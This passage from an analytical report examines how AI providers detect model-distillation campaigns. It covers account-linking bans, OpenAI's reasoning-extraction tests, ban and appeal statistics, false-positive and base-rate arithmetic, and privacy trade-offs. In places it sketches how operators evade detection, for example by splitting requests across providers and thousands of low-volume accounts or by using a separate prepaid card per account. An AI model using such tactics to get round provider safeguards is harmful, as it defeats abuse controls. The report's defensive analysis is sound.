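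These volume signals detect some of the methods in the advisory better than others. Comparing usage with subscription type could reveal ten developers sharing one premium subscription, because their combined usage may be ten times that of a typical subscriber. The same check could also flag an honest subscriber who leaves several agents running overnight. But the average account in the Alibaba case, at 26 exchanges a day, would probably not trigger any of the three volume checks.

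The second recommendation is to subtly alter the answers to suspected distillation requests, so that they are less useful for training. The agencies also say that the companies collecting these answers have sophisticated ways of checking their quality, so they may notice the changes. Honest customers are less likely to run such checks, so a customer suspected by mistake may rely on worse answers without knowing it. A suspended customer at least knows there is a problem to report.

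Finally, the agencies want providers to compare their data with other model companies, cloud platforms and resellers. Operators divide their work between providers for the same reason they divide it between accounts. Suppose an operator sends a million requests a day through 20,000 accounts, with 5,000 accounts at each of four providers. Each account sends 50 requests a day, and each provider sees at most a quarter of the campaign. If the operator used the same payment card once at each provider, no provider could detect the reuse from its own data.

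Sharing such information has legal risks because AI companies are competitors. RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress to clarify antitrust rules so that American labs could exchange information on detecting and preventing distillation. Anthropic has already passed technical indicators to other labs and cloud providers, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI shared details of its July case with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

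### OpenAI's bans on whole networks

OpenAI published a fuller account of its defences on 20 November 2026. As 日本時事新聞 explains, one defence checks individual requests and answers for attempts to extract reasoning. The other looks for links between accounts, using features of both the requests and the accounts, and OpenAI acts against the whole group once it concludes that the group broke the rules. OpenAI removes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in this way, and the number rose sharply in the summer. If the weekly figure is around 10,000, the 15,000 users in the July case are not many more than a typical week's removals.

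新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) says that the aim is to leave distillers with less material, obtained more slowly and at a higher cost. Removing a whole network at once is more effective than banning its accounts gradually. Suppose an operator has 20,000 accounts and can open 500 new ones a day. If the provider bans 500 a day, the operator loses no capacity, but if it bans all 20,000 on one day, the operator needs 40 days to replace them.

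That advantage depends on finding nearly all the accounts. If the provider finds only half, 10,000 remain active and the operator needs 20 days to recover. Accepting weaker links may help the provider find more, but every account it links wrongly also loses access. OpenAI gave no estimate of how often that happens.

The checks on individual requests have improved in OpenAI's own tests. AI models playing the attackers extracted reasoning from earlier questions 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. If real operators succeeded at the same rates, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,600 successes against the older system and 32 against the newer one, regardless of how many accounts they used. Real operators may do better or worse than OpenAI's simulated ones.

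Protecting a model's reasoning doesn't prevent distillation from its ordinary answers. A provider can train the model not to reveal its reasoning, but the model must still answer questions about programming or data analysis, because customers pay for those answers. To stop an operator from collecting millions of them, the provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same operator.

OpenAI also revised its usage policies on the same day. Under the revised policies, customers may not use its models or their output to create, grade or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. A company that resells direct access to the models now needs OpenAI's review and approval, but one that builds them into features of its own app does not. The two businesses can look alike in a request log, so with a list of approved resellers, OpenAI would at least know which accounts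 should be carrying other people's traffic.

### Who was behind the accounts

Showing that accounts are connected is easier than naming the company that benefited. A shared payment card can connect a thousand accounts, but it may belong to a reseller. Anthropic named a lab for each of the first three campaigns it reported, with what it calls high confidence. It used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and it compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product roadmap. The metadata is stronger evidence than the timing, because other labs might have wanted the same capabilities at about the same time. Anthropic hasn't published the metadata, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

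OpenAI published less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but Johnson points out that its announcement includes no technical evidence or reasoning for this. The attribution may be right, but readers cannot tell whether it rests on a matching name, a network address or something else, or how many of the 15,000 users belonged to the core cluster.

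Correctly identifying who sent the requests doesn't establish their purpose. According to the US agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. An engineer who does this breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions but isn't necessarily collecting training data. A provider has to look at the content of the requests to distinguish software development from training data collection. Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in the three campaigns against its models differed from normal use.

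The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, though OpenAI offers that model as a free download. These errors or oddities don't undermine the accusations as a whole, but they are a reason to want the evidence behind each entry.

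The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and Johnson asked Moonshot for a comment but printed no reply. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used and neutral technique. Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object that the companies lacked permission and used false accounts to hide their identities, which the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address.

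The Chinese government had already disputed a related claim in July, when the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its main model, Kimi K3. China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Some researchers were also sceptical because they saw a lack of evidence for distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

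Both sides could be partly right, since Moonshot might have collected Claude's answers even if much of Kimi K3's performance came from its own research. A provider's logs can help establish who collected the answers, but they don't record what happens to the answers after they leave the provider's servers. To find out how much the answers contributed to a rival model, an investigator would need that model's training data or a comparison with a version trained without the answers.

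## Mass bans and appeals: the cost of mistakes

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed 3.6% of the bans, 3.3% of the appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed 0.12% of all bans. In the next six months, according to Anthropic's July 2026 update, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The table also includes figures for late 2024 from Anthropic (2025).

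| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

None of these percentages is an error rate. Some honest people don't appeal because they don't know how or have already moved to another provider, and a reviewer can wrongly reject an appeal. The periods don't match exactly either, since someone banned in December may appeal in January.

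The published totals don't show how many bans in early 2026 were mistakes. Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes if it wrongly banned only the people whose appeals succeeded, and about 1.2 million if it was wrong just as often about people who didn't appeal. The second figure is probably much too high, because someone who opens thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal.

Throwaway accounts can also make a provider look more accurate than it is. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts and reverses 10,000 of those bans, or 10%. If it then bans another 900,000 accounts that a single program opened, and nobody appeals, the reversal rate falls to 1%, even though the same 10,000 honest people lost their accounts.

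The totals also combine bans for different offences. Anthropic says it bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported locations and breaches of its terms of service. Most of the 11.4 million bans may have been unrelated to distillation or other coordinated misuse.

A provider could estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. Facebook's security team did something similar when it checked the accounts SynchroTrap flagged. If reviewers found 30 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 4%, which would mean roughly 230,000 to 460,000 of the 11.4 million bans were mistaken.

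### The complaints about OpenAI in November 2026

On 7 November 2026, ChatGPT users began reporting that OpenAI had closed their free API, shared team and $200-a-month Pro accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified. Most of the users said they had received no email and found out when they tried to log in.

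Many of the complaints involved accounts that may have broken OpenAI's rules. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) lists people who had resold free API credit, shared seats on a subscription or run proxies that turned Codex into an API for others. It also lists student accounts and subscriptions bought in countries with lower prices. But some people said they were banned without having resold or shared anything, even when they used the free version to read academic papers.

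Several users said they were banned because they had been mistakenly linked to somebody else. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) describes a Pro subscriber who said OpenAI had closed the account over an alleged connection to a banned one. The subscriber claimed to have no other accounts, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Another user said OpenAI had rejected a detailed second appeal in about a minute, too fast for anyone to have read it.

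All of these reports come from users. 新浪财经's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) also reports that an automated system chose the accounts in batches, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reports that OpenAI's support account directed people who complained to the appeals process but didn't explain the closures. As of 9 November, OpenAI hadn't published a general explanation or the total number of accounts closed. On 20 November it described how it bans linked accounts together, which makes the users' explanation more plausible but doesn't establish why any of them lost an account.

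Complaints can't show how often OpenAI was wrong, because some people who broke the rules will deny it and some honest people will never post about their ban. OpenAI has admitted individual mistakes before. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI once banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" and restored the account 11 days later with an apology. After a similar wave of complaints in June, another user got an account back with an apology but found it had been switched from a paid plan to a free one.

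Around 2 November, OpenAI had also begun limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card. The limit makes reselling accounts harder, but it could also affect a family that pays for all its subscriptions with one card.

### Errors per request and errors per account

A provider can also block individual requests instead of closing accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 许超's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), these methods include a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that blocks attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests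 blocked by safeguards with false-positive rates below 0.1%.

The new defences also create extra work for some honest developers. A program that continues a conversation can send Claude's earlier reasoning back to the model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer models accept this reasoning only if nothing before it in the conversation has changed. If a program shortens old messages to save money, the API rejects the request or drops the reasoning, depending on the developer's choice. Anthropic applies this check by default to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

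A false-positive rate of 0.1% per request doesn't mean that only 0.1% of honest accounts are affected. If each honest request has a 0.1% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, the chance that an account sees at least one mistake after n requests is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Honest requests | Average number wrongly blocked | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
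| 5,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

A researcher who sends 5,000 test questions would lose about five answers to false alarms, which is a small loss. But a provider that suspended accounts after one blocked request would almost certainly suspend her. Anthropic reserves its tighter limits for repeated attempts, which is safer, though heavy customers still get more false alarms than light ones. Judging accounts by the share of their requests that are blocked would be fairer than counting the blocks.

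In practice, mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts each send the same number of requests, and one belongs to a company whose ordinary work looks like an attempt to extract a model's reasoning. If the classifier blocks every request from that company and no others, the overall false-positive rate is only 0.1%, even though the company can't use the service at all.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began. The 0.1% figure applies to the classifier's decisions about requests, so it can't be used as the error rate for those bans.

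### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are abusive. A test catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 4,500 abusive accounts and 9,950 legitimate ones (1% of 995,000), so only 31% of the flags are correct.

The provider could require a second test to flag an account before acting on it. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it would flag 90% of the 4,500 abusive accounts and 1% of the 9,950 honest accounts that the first test flagged. That would leave 4,050 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so 98% would be right. But the provider would miss 950 abusive accounts instead of 500.

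The number of honest accounts that both tests flag depends heavily on whether the tests' errors are independent. If both tests react to the same kind of legitimate work, for example, 30% of the honest accounts flagged by the first might also trigger the second.

| Rule | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
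| Both signals, independent mistakes | 4,050 | About 100 | 98% |
| Both signals, overlapping mistakes | 4,050 | 2,985 | 58% |

Before any test, there is one abusive account for every 199 honest ones. The first test flags 90% of abusive accounts and 1% of honest ones, which multiplies the odds that a flagged account is abusive by 90, to 90 to 199. An independent second test would multiply them by 90 again. When the two tests' mistakes overlap, the second test flags 90% of the abusive accounts that the first one flagged, but also 30% of the honest ones, so it only triples the odds.

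Signals from a single request log usually overlap. When a researcher runs 5,000 questions overnight, her account shows high volume, repetitive prompts and activity at an unusual hour. All three signals come from one honest job, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. A payment record is more independent of her request pattern, although members of one university department may share both a card and a deadline.

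Anthropic uses a second check in its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for harmful content. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. The first can produce more false positives because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. But both stages examine the same conversation, so if the first wrongly flags a harmless request, the second may too.

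Requiring two signals also makes evasion easier, because an operator only has to avoid one of them. A provider that bans accounts only when they both share a payment card and show coordinated timing will miss an operator who buys a separate prepaid card for each account.

### Choosing a response

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a flagged account is abusive, B the benefit of acting against an abusive account, and H the harm of acting against an honest one. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

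p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a wrongful ban does 20 times as much harm as a correct ban does good, the provider should ban an account only if p is above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If a mistaken rate limit does only a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for a rate limit is 9%. In the base-rate example, one signal (31%) or two overlapping signals (58%) would justify the rate limit but not the ban. Two independent signals (98%) would justify both.

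| Response | Cost of a mistake to an honest customer | Effect on an operator with thousands of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Review by staff | Little, unless staff read private text | None until the review ends |
| Rate limit | Slower work, perhaps a missed deadline | Small if each account sends few requests |
| Request for verification | Time and personal information | Needs a convincing identity for each account |
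| Suspension | No service until an appeal succeeds | Loses the use of those accounts |
| Ban on a whole network | Loss of the account, for everyone wrongly linked | Loses most of its capacity at once |

Having staff review accounts does the least harm but takes the most work. At ten minutes each, the 14,450 accounts flagged by the first test would take about 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks for one person, and the operator would keep collecting answers in the meantime.

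Rate limits do little against coordinated misuse when each account sends as few requests as the accounts in the Alibaba campaign did. Verification is more promising because its cost to an operator grows with the number of accounts. If a convincing false identity costs $5, verifying 20,000 accounts costs $100,000, while an honest customer has to verify only once.

Anthropic uses verification to widen access as well as to restrict it. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that paying customers can apply for.

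Another option is to ask the customer for an explanation. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports an anonymous Hacker News poster's claim that Anthropic accused their company of distillation and gave it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated tests, which run whenever it changes its AI settings, had triggered the accusation. Other users suggested that a stolen key might be the cause. The poster didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by 26 November, so the story remains unproven. If it is true, a day is very little time for a company to find a stolen key or document its tests, particularly at a weekend.

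Cornelißen recommends using separate keys for production, testing and benchmarks. A company could then switch off a suspicious testing key while its product keeps running. A provider could do the same, which would be much less harmful than suspending the whole account.

When a provider bans a whole network of linked accounts, one mistaken link can hurt many people. Suppose 3,000 students share a university's network address, and a reseller also uses it for a few accounts. If the provider treats the address as proof of common ownership, it will close the accounts of 3,000 innocent students. The provider could reduce this risk by banning only the accounts with several strong links to the reseller and asking the other users for verification.

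Providers can also reduce the harm of a wrongful ban. Anthropic lets people on its Free, Pro and Max plans export their data after banning them for violating its usage policy. Several of the OpenAI users who complained in November said they had lost access to years of chats, notes or diaries.

### The privacy cost of better evidence

Keeping longer histories and linking accounts better would prevent some mistakes, but the provider would also learn more about its customers. A year of request times can show when someone sleeps, goes on holiday or changes jobs, even if the provider never stores a prompt.

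For some purposes, the provider can keep much less data. To calculate the mean and variance of an account's daily requests, it needs only the number of days, the sum of the daily counts and the sum of their squares. For the counts 2, 8, 4 and 6, these are 4, 20 and 120, so the mean is 20 ÷ 4 = 5 and the variance is 120 ÷ 4 − 5² = 5. The provider could then delete the daily counts and still judge whether the next day's volume was unusual.

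However, the provider can look for synchrony only if it keeps dated usage counts for each account, including the many honest ones it needs for comparison. Detecting coordination therefore requires more data about innocent people than tracking each person's usual volume does.

Linking two accounts can reveal what neither reveals alone. Someone might use one account at work and another, under a different name, to ask about an illness. A shared device could connect the two. Once that link is on record, someone could steal it or demand it through legal channels. Anthropic notes that government and police requests can cover records other than the content of conversations.

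Identity checks also burden honest customers, who have to give up their anonymity to clear their names this way. According to a copy of Anthropic's help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, the company uses the checks to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. Fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation, which sets no specific number of days for AI logs. OpenAI's default 30-day limit on abuse-monitoring logs would leave too little text to compare this month's tasks with last year's, although a provider could keep simple task counts for longer.

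EU law also requires some public reporting on enforcement. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated classifiers and action against accounts, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai, the company's chat service. It doesn't cover the API, where a business may depend on one account to keep its product running.

Customers can keep some of the evidence themselves. Cornelißen advises companies to log how much they use a model, what they use it for and which program sent each request, and to keep the history of their test code. A company could then explain a suspicious spike even if the provider had not stored every prompt. Most people with a personal subscription don't keep such records, so they would have a harder time proving the provider had made a mistake.
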